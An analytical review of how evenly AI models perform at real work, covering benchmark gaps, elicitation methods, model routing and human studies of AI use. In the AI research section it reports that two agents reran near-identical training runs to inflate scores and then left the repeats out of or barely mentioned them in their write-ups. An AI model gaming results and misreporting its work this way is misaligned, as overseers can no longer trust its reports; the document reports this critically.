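The models' different release dates explain little of this. In early 2026, GPT-5.2 at its highest setting won or tied 71% of GDPval comparisons, while GPT-5.2 completed only 2.5% of the freelance projects.

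The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the longer freelance projects than on the shorter ones, and if anything slightly better. Length therefore probably doesn't explain the difference in results, even though the freelance projects take people about four times as long on average. The finding is also a reason not to summarise ability at such work by a time horizon. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours, but they could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game.

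The type of output probably matters more. More than half of GDPval's tasks rely on research, and most end in text or an office file. Most of the freelance projects end in visual or audio work, because evaluators had to be able to judge the results in a web browser. That rule excluded work such as back-end programming, even though coding is one of the things models do best. The two tests cover different abilities, and neither is a representative sample of office or freelance work.

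The tests also differ in how much one mistake lowers the score. Suppose a project has ten parts and a model gets each of them right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete 0.9^10, or about 35%, of such projects without a mistake. A test that gives credit for each part would still score the model at 90%, even if the client needs all ten parts to be right. The two BusinessCaseBench scores differ for the same reason, since both come from the same answers.

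That gap is smaller than it would be if the model's mistakes were independent. The checklists average about 14 items. If Sonnet 4.6 had missed items at random and every checklist had been of average length, only about 19% of its answers would have been complete, but nearly 50% were. Varying checklist lengths may account for some of the difference, but its size suggests that the misses are concentrated in certain questions.

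In the freelance projects, a single flaw was often enough to make work fail, even when it looked good at first. One client wanted an existing engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5's design was much better than earlier models', but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen and had no surface textures.

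The right test therefore depends on whether someone will check the model's work before it is used. A person who will review and repair a draft can benefit from a model that is usually close. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that, even at 2025 levels of quality, an expert could save time and money by trying the model, reviewing the result and doing the job alone if necessary. The project-level figure is the relevant one for anyone who wants to send the result straight to a client.

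The work of newer models can still be partly right without being good enough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading criteria. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a later round of six models, including the successors to those two, and finds that none met Epoch's standard for employees. The tasks come from a single organisation, but unlike most benchmark tasks, they require a model to find the relevant context itself.

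### How well categories predict failure

Gans recommends that developers publish scores by category, which assumes that categories capture much of the unevenness. BusinessCaseBench can be used to check this assumption because Patel and colleagues sorted its questions by both business discipline and O\*NET work activity.

Average scores by work activity range from 70.9% for identifying business opportunities to the maximum for some kinds of explanation and mathematical analysis, but the activities at both extremes have only three to six questions each. Average scores for the ten activities with at least 20 questions are all between 81% and 89%. Scores vary somewhat more by discipline, from 80.1% in marketing and sales to 95.0% in business and government relations, and the order of disciplines is nearly the same for all three main models.

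Yet the discipline and type of question (numerical or not, for example) account for only about 5% of the variation in scores. The case a question comes from accounts for 22%, and nearly half of the variation is among questions about the same case. So a business school could use the discipline scores to estimate how well a model will do in its marketing course overall, but a student could learn little from them about which marketing answers to distrust.

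In finance, the models averaged 85.9% on questions about real companies but 70.9% on questions about fictional ones. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models had read about the real companies during training. If so, a bank that tests a model on well-known firms will overestimate how well it values a private company that has never been in the news. Questions that look equally hard to an analyst can differ in difficulty for a model because of its training data.

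The models also have different weak spots. All three main models scored 70% or less on only 43 of the 615 questions, and taking the best of the three answers to each question would raise the average to 92.8%. Using a second model can therefore make up for some of the first one's weaknesses, but only if the user can tell which answer is better.

Progress is uneven too. Over about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, OpenAI's models gained 29.0 percentage points on numerical questions and 20.8 on the rest, which reduced an old weakness. But Fable 5 did no better than the smaller Sonnet 4.6 under partial credit, though it completed nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8. Patel and colleagues suggest that developers aimed Fable 5 at software engineering and that this didn't carry over to business analysis. The checklists may also leave little room for higher scores, because an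 answer better than the instructor's earns no extra credit and may lose some if it leaves out a point the instructor included.

### Unevenness within AI research

Performance is uneven even in AI research, where developers use their own models every day and can judge the results themselves. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), covers the coding agents that its researchers use. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, and in 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users.

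Monitoring a training run and writing serving code both require knowledge of AI systems, and an outsider might not guess which is harder for an agent. One plausible explanation for the difference is that monitoring means looking for known signs of trouble, while serving code has to be both correct and fast inside a large existing system. OpenAI's figures don't show whether this explanation is right.

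The remaining 75% of tasks include any that an agent finished after a researcher stepped in, so 75% is not a failure rate, although the summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, treats it as one. An agent that needs one correction may still save hours. The percentages also don't describe a fixed set of tasks, because researchers choose what to hand over. They may give agents only the serving work that looks manageable, in which case 25% overstates the agents' ability. They may also have started to delegate harder work as the agents improved. OpenAI gives this warning about a related comparison, in which success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

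Epoch AI avoided this problem by setting the task itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an October test of whether models can invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The human method teaches a model from its own previous mistakes. Epoch tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on the human method. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

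Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after Epoch excluded gains from luck and adjusted for the technique slowing down training. Even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both acknowledged in their own notes that this would inflate the result. Sol left the repeats out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

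Besides lacking ideas, models seem to have trouble carrying out a research idea they already know. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch was finishing the study, and both had probably seen the human paper in training. Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried the method but gave it up after several bad results. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original.

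OpenAI's percentages count successful tasks, while Epoch's measures how much of one improvement a model recovered, so they can't be compared directly. Epoch's result also comes from a single published success. Most human ideas never get that far, and a typical researcher with the same computing budget might also have found little. In both studies, agents did well when someone else had defined the problem narrowly and did badly when they had to manage a whole investigation. The misleading write-ups also make whole investigations harder to check. A researcher can quickly check an alarm about a training run, but Epoch had to examine the experiments behind every result the agents reported.

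### What the tests leave out

Most occupations have no test of this kind. GDPval tests 44 of the 831 occupations in its wage data. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks that cover 36 more, including purchasing managers and environmental scientists. Together they cover 80, roughly a tenth of all occupations (the two lists classify jobs slightly differently). Their share of the economy is larger, because GDPval's designers chose occupations with large wage bills. But *Joules-to-GDP* has, on average, no more than about two tasks for each occupation it adds, which is too few to show how good a model is at any of those occupations. Wang and colleagues' count of agent benchmarks covers more tests, but it found them concentrated in computing, and they don't fill these gaps.

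Even for the occupations they cover, the tests leave out much of the job. GDPval excludes physical work, tasks that require talking to other people, and tasks that depend on unwritten know-how, personal data or a company's own software. It also gives the model all the relevant background. Patwardhan and colleagues found that performance fell when they gave less, which is closer to how managers assign work. The freelance index leaves out projects that need discussion with the client. A high score on property managers' tasks, for instance, would reflect writing a letter to a tenant but not inspecting the flat or arguing about the deposit.

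Physical work appears to be a weakness as well as an untested area. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks. We can't assume that models are also weak at everything else the tests leave out. Without a test or a record of people trying, nobody knows whether models are bad or surprisingly good at work that depends on unwritten know-how.

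Other work is missing because its results are hard to check. Mazeika and colleagues dropped search engine optimisation because it takes time to see whether a website has risen in the rankings. The results of strategic advice take even longer to appear. BusinessCaseBench instead compares answers with an instructor's, and by that measure the models scored only 0.8 percentage points lower on subjective questions than on objective ones. But a model earns those points by raising the same considerations as the instructor, and its advice could still have been bad for the company. The grading checklist also has no penalty for extra material, so an answer that covers every item but invents a sales figure can get full marks.

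Automated judges save money, but their errors can grow as models improve. The Center for AI Safety built one for the freelance projects and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four earlier systems matched the human evaluators'. On newer models it was far too lenient, passing 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects where people had passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's where people had passed 8.3%. It still ranked the models in about the right order. To catch the fake bathroom picture, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, but current models operate professional software badly. The judge therefore tends to miss faults in the same kinds of work that the model it is judging does badly.

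Margondai and colleagues cite an audit that found errors in the official answers to 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Frontier models now score above 90% on it. A model that answered every question correctly could score as low as 93.5%, because it would be marked wrong where the answer key is wrong. A model that scores 94% has therefore probably reproduced some of the key's mistakes, and may be less accurate than its score suggests.

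## How the way a model is tested changes what it appears able to do

A benchmark score measures how a model performs in one setup. A single success shows that the model has an ability, but even repeated failures don't rule it out, because the model might still succeed with a clearer request, a search tool or a second attempt. A test therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. Nobody can try every setup, so researchers measure the elicitation gap by changing one part of the setup at a time and keeping the model the same.

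A score can also overstate ability, for example if the model guessed correctly or the judge was lenient, so it is a lower bound on ability only when the successes are genuine and repeatable.

### Wording and worked examples

The easiest part of a test to change is the wording of the request. *Humains-Junior* (2025) compares how accurately four models answered factual questions with a plain prompt and with a structured one. GPT-4o rose from 73.5% to 85.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 88.3% to 93.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 78.7% to 81.3%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 74.3% to 74.0%. With only 100 questions, chance could explain all but the first of these changes. Still, a buyer comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have seen no real difference with the plain prompt, but an 11-point lead for GPT-4o with the structured one.

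A prompt that helps one model can hurt its successor. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tests three generations of models on 100 maths problems. Asked plainly, they scored 86%, 88% and 97%. Asking them to reason step by step added 5, 5 and 2 points. A more elaborate prompt did even better on the first two models, but on the newest it scored 2 points below the step-by-step request, and a rerun with 1,317 problems confirmed the reversal. It is less clear that step-by-step prompting is becoming less useful, because a model that already scores 97% can gain at most three points.

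A user can also show the model some solved problems first, and even their order can matter. In an earlier experiment, GPT-3 had to judge whether film reviews were positive. Rearranging the same examples raised its accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%. A tester who happened to use the bad order would have concluded that GPT-3 could not do the task.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used worked examples to make models reason at greater length. They put eight solved word problems before each new one. The standard examples gave only the answers, while the chain-of-thought examples also gave the steps. One new problem concerned a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 after the standard examples, but after the chain-of-thought examples it subtracted 20, added 6 and correctly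 answered 9.

On GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step math word problems, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores when the prompt included chain-of-thought examples, which show the reasoning steps that lead to each answer. The examples made little difference or lowered scores on problems that take a single step. They also didn't help models with far fewer than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

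Wei and colleagues then tested which part of the method was responsible. Printing a row of dots before the answer gave the model room for extra computation without reasoning in words, and its score stayed about the same. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either, so the examples were not simply helping the model recall relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation helped little on GSM8K. Working through the steps in words before answering seems to have been the useful part.

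### Putting the gains on one scale

A gain on film reviews is hard to compare with a gain on arithmetic, so Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such gains into training computation. If a model trained with computation C reaches a certain score with a calculator, and would have needed computation C′ to reach the same score without one, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the calculator improves the score on this test as much as training with five times the computation would.

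| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | Over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many benchmarks | About 10 times |
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
| Scaffold (an agent called LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | About 80 times |
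| Choosing among 100 attempts with a trained checker | Over 26 on a maths test | About 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | Unchanged |

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on published experiments. They looked for cases in which a small model with an enhancement beat a larger one without it, so most of their figures are minimums. For example, Toolformer, which has 6.7 billion parameters and can call a calculator, a search engine and a calendar, beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computation to train. Toolformer's model itself changed somewhat, because it needed some fine-tuning to learn to use its tools, which took about 0.1% of the computation used in its original training.

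A gain of 20 on one test does not make a model as useful as one with 20 times the training, because more training tends to help with most tasks, while a calculator does not help with writing a letter to a client. The figures also come from old models. Current models often have reasoning and tools built in, so ordinary users probably get some of these gains automatically, and giving a 2026 model a calculator may help much less.

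### Scaffolds, repeated attempts and further training

Scaffolds can still make a large difference to recent models. Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, asked strong models to build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The study used four benchmarks about what people in a story believe, want or know about each other's beliefs. Each builder used 195 questions with answers to test its scaffold and revise it after examining the errors. A person then ran the finished scaffold on a test set of 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 0.49 across the benchmarks on its own and 0.91 with the best scaffold.

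The scaffolds raised GPT-5.4-mini's score to 0.91 by sorting questions by type, moving the steps it did unreliably into ordinary program code, and forcing its answers into the right format, rather than by making it reason more. On one of the four benchmarks, the builders found rules that could answer the questions, so some of the improvement came from the test being easy to program. On the other three, Qian and colleagues think the scaffolds did reduce the reasoning the model had to do. Either way, 0.91 is the score of a model and a program together. An employer may care only about that combined score, but would also need a supply of similar questions with known answers.

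In the same experiments, Qian and colleagues ran one builder, Claude Opus 4.7, at several reasoning-effort settings and found that it produced better scaffolds at higher settings. Reasoning effort therefore affected the quality of the software a model wrote for another model, as well as the answers it gave.

Repeated attempts help most when the model learns from each one. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers* (2026), models proposed molecules, and a program scored them for properties such as the ability to block a particular enzyme. On the enzyme task, Claude Opus 5's ten best molecules averaged 0.356 in a single turn and 0.609 over several turns with feedback. Both approaches had a limit of 210 scored molecules. The older Opus 4.8 sometimes did worse over several turns, scoring 0.355 on another task compared with 0.449 in a single turn, but with five runs of each kind this could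 be chance.

Feedback can also produce a solution that works only on the cases the model has practised. *FrontierOR* (2026) tests whether models can write fast programs for large planning problems. On the first attempt, the best model scored 39% on a measure that combines solution quality and speed relative to a commercial solver. Systems that repeatedly revised their programs did substantially better on the practice cases, but some of the improvement did not carry over to new ones. A team that refines its prompts on ten old leases should therefore set aside a few others to test the final prompts.

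The effect of further training is the most difficult to interpret, because training changes the model. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) proposes calling it elicitation when training only makes a model do more reliably what it could already sometimes do, and creation when the model could not previously reach the behaviour. A model that goes from solving a kind of puzzle once in 50 attempts to 45 times in 50 already had the ability. If it solved none in 50 before training, whether it had the ability depends on whether it would have succeeded in the next 5,000 attempts. Estimates of the elicitation gap that include fine-tuning may therefore count some new ability as hidden ability.

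Training can lower a score too. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) measures how much of an unfamiliar environment an agent discovers when it has no instructions. A small model, Qwen3-4B, covered 28.5% of the checkpoints before reinforcement learning aimed at completing tasks, and 18.8% after. Developers who specialise a model may make it worse, or make it look worse, at something nobody thought to retest.

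No study has measured the whole elicitation gap for one current model. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of published AI research, illustrates the gap with public results on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. It starts from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% and applies nine downgrades, including less reasoning, no tools and a poorer scaffold, to reach 9.9%. But the paper estimates six of the nine steps from loosely related comparisons, and in the other three the model changed as well as the setup, so the drop partly reflects differences between newer and older models. The paper's simpler calculation is more useful. If nine parts of a setup each remove 10% of the remaining performance, and the losses are independent, 39% (0.9^9) remains, so a test with no single serious flaw could still miss most of what a model can do.

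### Choosing the best answer with hindsight

Each comparison so far has involved one model, but a firm can use several. Since models have different weak spots, using the best model for each question should work better than using any single model for all of them. Fowler, Smith and colleagues estimated the gain in *The Capability Frontier* (June 2026). They gave 21 models the questions from 16 benchmarks, mostly in coding, and collected ten answers from each model to each question.

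| Way of choosing | Average score | Average cut in errors |
|---|---|---|
| The best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | |
| The best model for each question | 88.8% | 54% |
| Any correct answer, with one attempt per model | 91.7% | 66% |
| Any correct answer, with ten attempts per model | 95.2% | 82% |

The second row requires a statistical correction. Suppose that 21 models each have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. After ten attempts each, the luckiest will typically have about eight correct answers, so anyone who picks it as the best will put its accuracy at about 80% instead of 50%. Fowler and colleagues estimated and removed this bias. It was small on average, but correcting for it lowered the score on one coding benchmark from 53.6% to 49.1%.

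The study's subtitle is misleading in claiming that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance. The 82% is a reduction in errors, and the average score rose by about 13 percentage points. The 82% is also an average of 16 percentages, so a benchmark where the best model was already nearly perfect counts as much as a hard one. On one Python test, choosing the best model for each question raised the score from 97.4% to 99.5%, which cut errors by 80%. On Terminal-Bench, where agents carry out tasks on a computer, the score rose by four times as many points, from 40.8% to 49.0%, but errors fell by only 14%. If we average the scores first, errors fall by 36% in the second row (from 17.6% to 11.2%) and by 73% in the last row (from 17.6% to 4.8%).

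No user can reach any of these figures, because each depends on information available only after grading. To get the 54%, a user would have to know in advance which model is most likely to answer their exact question correctly. Fowler and colleagues could estimate that because they had ten graded answers from every model, but a lawyer with a new question has none. To get the 82%, someone would have to pick out a correct answer from more than 200, without error and at no cost.

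GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions with four options each, shows the problem clearly. The best single model scored 94%, while hindsight selection from one attempt by each of the 21 models scored 100%. That perfect score requires only that at least one model pick the right option on each question, perhaps by guessing. Ten attempts from every model also cost about 55 times as much, on average, as one attempt from the best model.

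Users can get closer to the best result the available models can produce when answers are easy to check. A programmer with good automated tests can request several versions and keep one that passes. Someone asking for strategic advice can't test the answers this way and must choose a model beforehand. Programs called routers try to make that choice, with mixed results. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) found that several recent routers, including a commercial one, did no better than always using the best single model. The router in *Beyond GPT-5* (2025) learned each model's strengths from questions with known answers. It beat each individual model at the same cost, and reached 90% of GPT-5's performance for 63% less money. Routers may therefore save a firm money on familiar work well before they can find the best model for an unusual question.

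### Published research on older models

People who never test a model themselves may rely on published studies, which also have an elicitation gap. In the September 2026 version of their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. A language model read the titles and abstracts and kept 18,574 papers that tested named models on practical tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education.

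One study compared the best model in each paper it reviewed with the best one publicly available when the tests took place, using an index that combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year. Researchers moved to better models, but the frontier rose faster, by about 12.5 points a year.

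Readers often cannot tell how far a result applies. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. Only 21.2% of full texts on models with a reasoning mode report whether it was on. A doctor might read that AI fails at diagnosis when the researchers tested a small, cheap model with reasoning off and no access to medical references. If the doctor then never tries a better model, the study has contributed to Gans's abstention trap.

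The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. Only 18.4% of the full texts say when the tests were run. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. If they assume no delay, the median gap is 14.84 points, and if they assume a year's delay, it is 3.83. Among the 746 papers that state a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap is 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure.

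Those 746 papers may not be typical. Medical papers state the date far more often than coding papers do, and authors careful enough to report it may also choose newer models. But the figure could equally be low because the assumed dates for many of the other papers are too late. The best-supported conclusion is that published research usually lags behind the frontier, possibly by only a modest amount.

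A gap also does not make a finding wrong. If GPT-4o misreads heart traces, that remains true of GPT-4o, and a newer model might misread them too. If old models were causing the negative conclusions, papers with negative conclusions would be expected to have used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor checked for this and found no sign of it, though they did not rerun any of the studies. Testing a cheaper model can also be reasonable, since it may be the one a hospital can afford. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to repeat the comparison with affordable models only, but did not have the historical prices.

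### Using models to test other models

Even an up-to-date researcher tests only the tasks that come to mind. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, handed the search to a model. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject". The two can be copies of the same model. The process starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting, and then runs in a loop:

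1. The scientist looks at a sample of the archive and writes a new type of task as program code, with instructions and a scoring rule.
2. It discards the task if it is too similar to earlier ones.
3. The subject attempts the task several times, reasoning step by step.
4. The code scores the answers, or a model does so if the task is open-ended. Tasks that the subject consistently solves go into the archive as capabilities, and tasks it consistently fails go in as failures.

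Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o both set the tasks and attempt them. Over 5,000 rounds, this produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, from code to legal interpretation, at about $0.10 per task. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that they could not find online, but failed to carry out three simple operations in a row. When told to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog".

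Human reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and mostly agreed with the automatic scoring about which answers were correct (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the automatic scores were somewhat too high, and they were least reliable on the hardest tasks, where an undiscovered ability would be most interesting. One of the showcased successes is also doubtful. GPT-4o had to identify a solid from its outlines. The front view showed a square base with a triangular top, but GPT-4o described a plain pyramid and gave it two different heights, 3 units and 5.

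The method also has no clear stopping point, since about a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 took over as scientist, it generated 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, including tasks on invented languages and music theory that GPT-4o had not proposed. The results therefore depend on which model proposes the tasks. The search was also limited to text tasks with a single exchange, and the only help the subject received was step-by-step reasoning, so a recorded failure shows only that the subject failed under those conditions.

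Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, tried to reduce the testing needed to find out what a model can do. They had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and write 8,529 problems. Their system can then choose the next capability to test by finding where its estimate of the model's score is least certain, much as Gans's ideal learner does. It can also estimate some scores without testing, by assuming that a model does about equally well on similar capabilities. That assumption may suit mathematics better than business, where Patel and colleagues found that the discipline and type of question explained little about which answers were wrong.

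The test was also limited because o4-mini wrote the problems, solved them and checked the solutions. The system removed any it judged unsolved or wrongly solved, so few problems too hard for o4-mini can have remained. The test could therefore reveal a stronger model's weaknesses but hardly any abilities that o4-mini lacked.

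## Experiments on whether workers and firms can find where AI helps

Tests of a model alone leave out the person who decides which tasks to give it. Researchers have therefore run experiments with consultants, programmers and company founders. They usually choose at random who gets AI or help in using it, because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't, and comparing the two groups would mix the effect of AI with those differences.

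### Consultants with GPT-4

The term "jagged technological frontier" comes from an experiment that Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in May and June 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm. Each consultant first did a task without AI to establish a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each one to work without AI, with a tool based on GPT-4 (the most capable model at the time), or with the same tool and a short overview of how to write prompts.

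About half of them, 385 people, spent 90 minutes developing a new shoe for a neglected market. The project had 18 parts, from listing ten ideas to writing a press release and outlining an article. The other 373 received a case about Kleding, a retailer with three brands. They used a spreadsheet of financial data and interviews with company insiders to advise the chief executive on which brand to invest in. The researchers chose the shoe project as work that GPT-4 could do well, and the Kleding case as work it could not.

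| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality out of 10 | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Shoe project: share of parts completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last part | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| Kleding case: correct brand | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Kleding case: coherence out of 10 | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |
| Kleding case: minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |

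On the shoe project, the consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the parts, worked 25.1% faster and wrote better answers. On the Kleding case, about 65% of those with AI chose the right brand, compared with 84% of those without it. The paper's abstract describes those with AI as 19% less likely to be correct, but the gap is 19 percentage points, or about 22% in relative terms.

The memos also became more coherent as they became less accurate, so a manager who judged them by their coherence would have preferred the group that was wrong most often.

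The overview of prompting raised quality slightly on the shoe project, but the consultants who received it did 11 points worse on Kleding than those who had GPT-4 alone. With about 120 people in each group, chance could explain the difference. Still, these results give no evidence that teaching people to write better prompts helps them recognize when to distrust the answer.

Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in his newsletter One Useful Thing that the firm deliberately picked a case GPT-4 would get wrong, and that this "wasn't easy". The experiment shows that such tasks existed in 2023, but not how often a consultant would have met one. The ratio of 18 parts to one case was a design choice, so it can't be used to estimate the usual mix of work.

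Each consultant also saw only one of the two kinds of work, so nobody had to decide which assignments to hand over to AI. The experiment measured how much people trusted a bad answer once they had it. It did not test whether they could have guessed beforehand that the shoe project was safe to hand over and the Kleding case was not.

It is unclear whether current models would still fail the case. The closest recent evidence is the business-school benchmark described earlier, in which strong 2026 models met most of the grading checklist but gave complete answers only about half the time. A current model might well choose the right brand. But the brief is public, and the model's training data could have included discussions of the answer, so a fair retest would need a new case of the same type.

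### What people infer from a single answer

To decide which tasks to give a language model, people have to generalise from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured how people do this in an online survey (*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, 2024). Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. Any change showed what the participant had inferred about the first question from the model's answer to the second.

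Each participant did this for 15 pairs of questions. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, on subjects ranging from law to tracking footballers as they swap positions. In a pilot with random pairs, most people did not change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used its predictions to choose most of the later pairs. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

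People's inferences were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's minds and one that did not, BERT identified which was which about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used only whether the model's first answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that people are more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer (46% on average) than after a right one (32%). In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour did little to change expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them.

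This way of judging ability works less well for language models than for people. A person who cannot name a colour is unlikely to know much chemistry. But Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question about saving and spending, which made people more confident that it could do a simple sum, and it got the sum wrong. It also solved one of the football puzzles and then failed another that was worded almost identically.

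A more capable model can do more harm than a weaker one if users overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. The weaker one can do only arithmetic, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable kind that students learn first. A user has ten questions of each type. The user sees that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, gives it only those questions, and gets ten right answers. But the user assumes that the stronger model can do all mathematics, gives it all 30 questions, and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user would have been better off with the weaker model.

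To find out whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their answers. The score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here *y* is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, *b* is the person's estimate of the chance that it will, and α (alpha) is the weight given to errors. An α of 1 represents a user who relies on the model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right, and an α of 99 represents one who requires 99%. The researchers averaged the scores and rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1.

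At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.466. At 99% the order reversed, with Alpaca first at 0.392 and GPT-4 last at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which leads them to use the models where they fail.

The second result is weaker than it sounds. When errors have 99 times the weight of successes, the score depends almost entirely on how doubtful people were about the questions the model got wrong. GPT-4's score means that people gave it, on average, about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong, and Alpaca's means about 61%. This tiny difference comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the estimates of people's beliefs came from BERT, not directly from the participants. Nobody in the study delegated anything, and a user who insisted on 99%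 confidence would rarely rely on a model that seemed 62% likely to be right.

The figures do support the more modest conclusion that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than Alpaca, but people were no better at anticipating those that remained. However, these people had seen only one answer, and someone who works with a model every day has far more evidence to judge by.

### Developers who thought they were faster

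Programmers ought to be good at judging where AI helps, because they can usually run the code and see whether it works. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR with 16 developers between February and June 2025. They worked on open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code and that they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

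Each developer listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether AI was allowed. Because the job was fixed before the flip, a developer could not appear more productive by writing longer code or splitting the work into smaller pieces. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Over the 246 jobs, Becker and colleagues compared average times with the formula

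S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers were free to work without AI when they did not expect it to help. If they had known exactly where it saved time, being allowed to use it should not have slowed them down. The result suggests that they often used AI on tasks where it made them slower, and did not notice. They may have had other reasons to use it, such as making the work less tiring, but that would not explain why they believed they had been faster.

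Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that might have caused the slowdown, such as the projects' size and quality standards. They found evidence that five contributed, but warned that many of these would not apply elsewhere. An earlier trial at Google had the opposite result. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex task of the kind found in large firms, and estimated that AI reduced the time it took by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. The engineers used tools from the summer of 2024, before the METR trial, so better models probably don't explain the better result. The results may differ because the researchers at Google set the task, while the METR developers brought jobs from code they had known for years, where an assistant had less to add.

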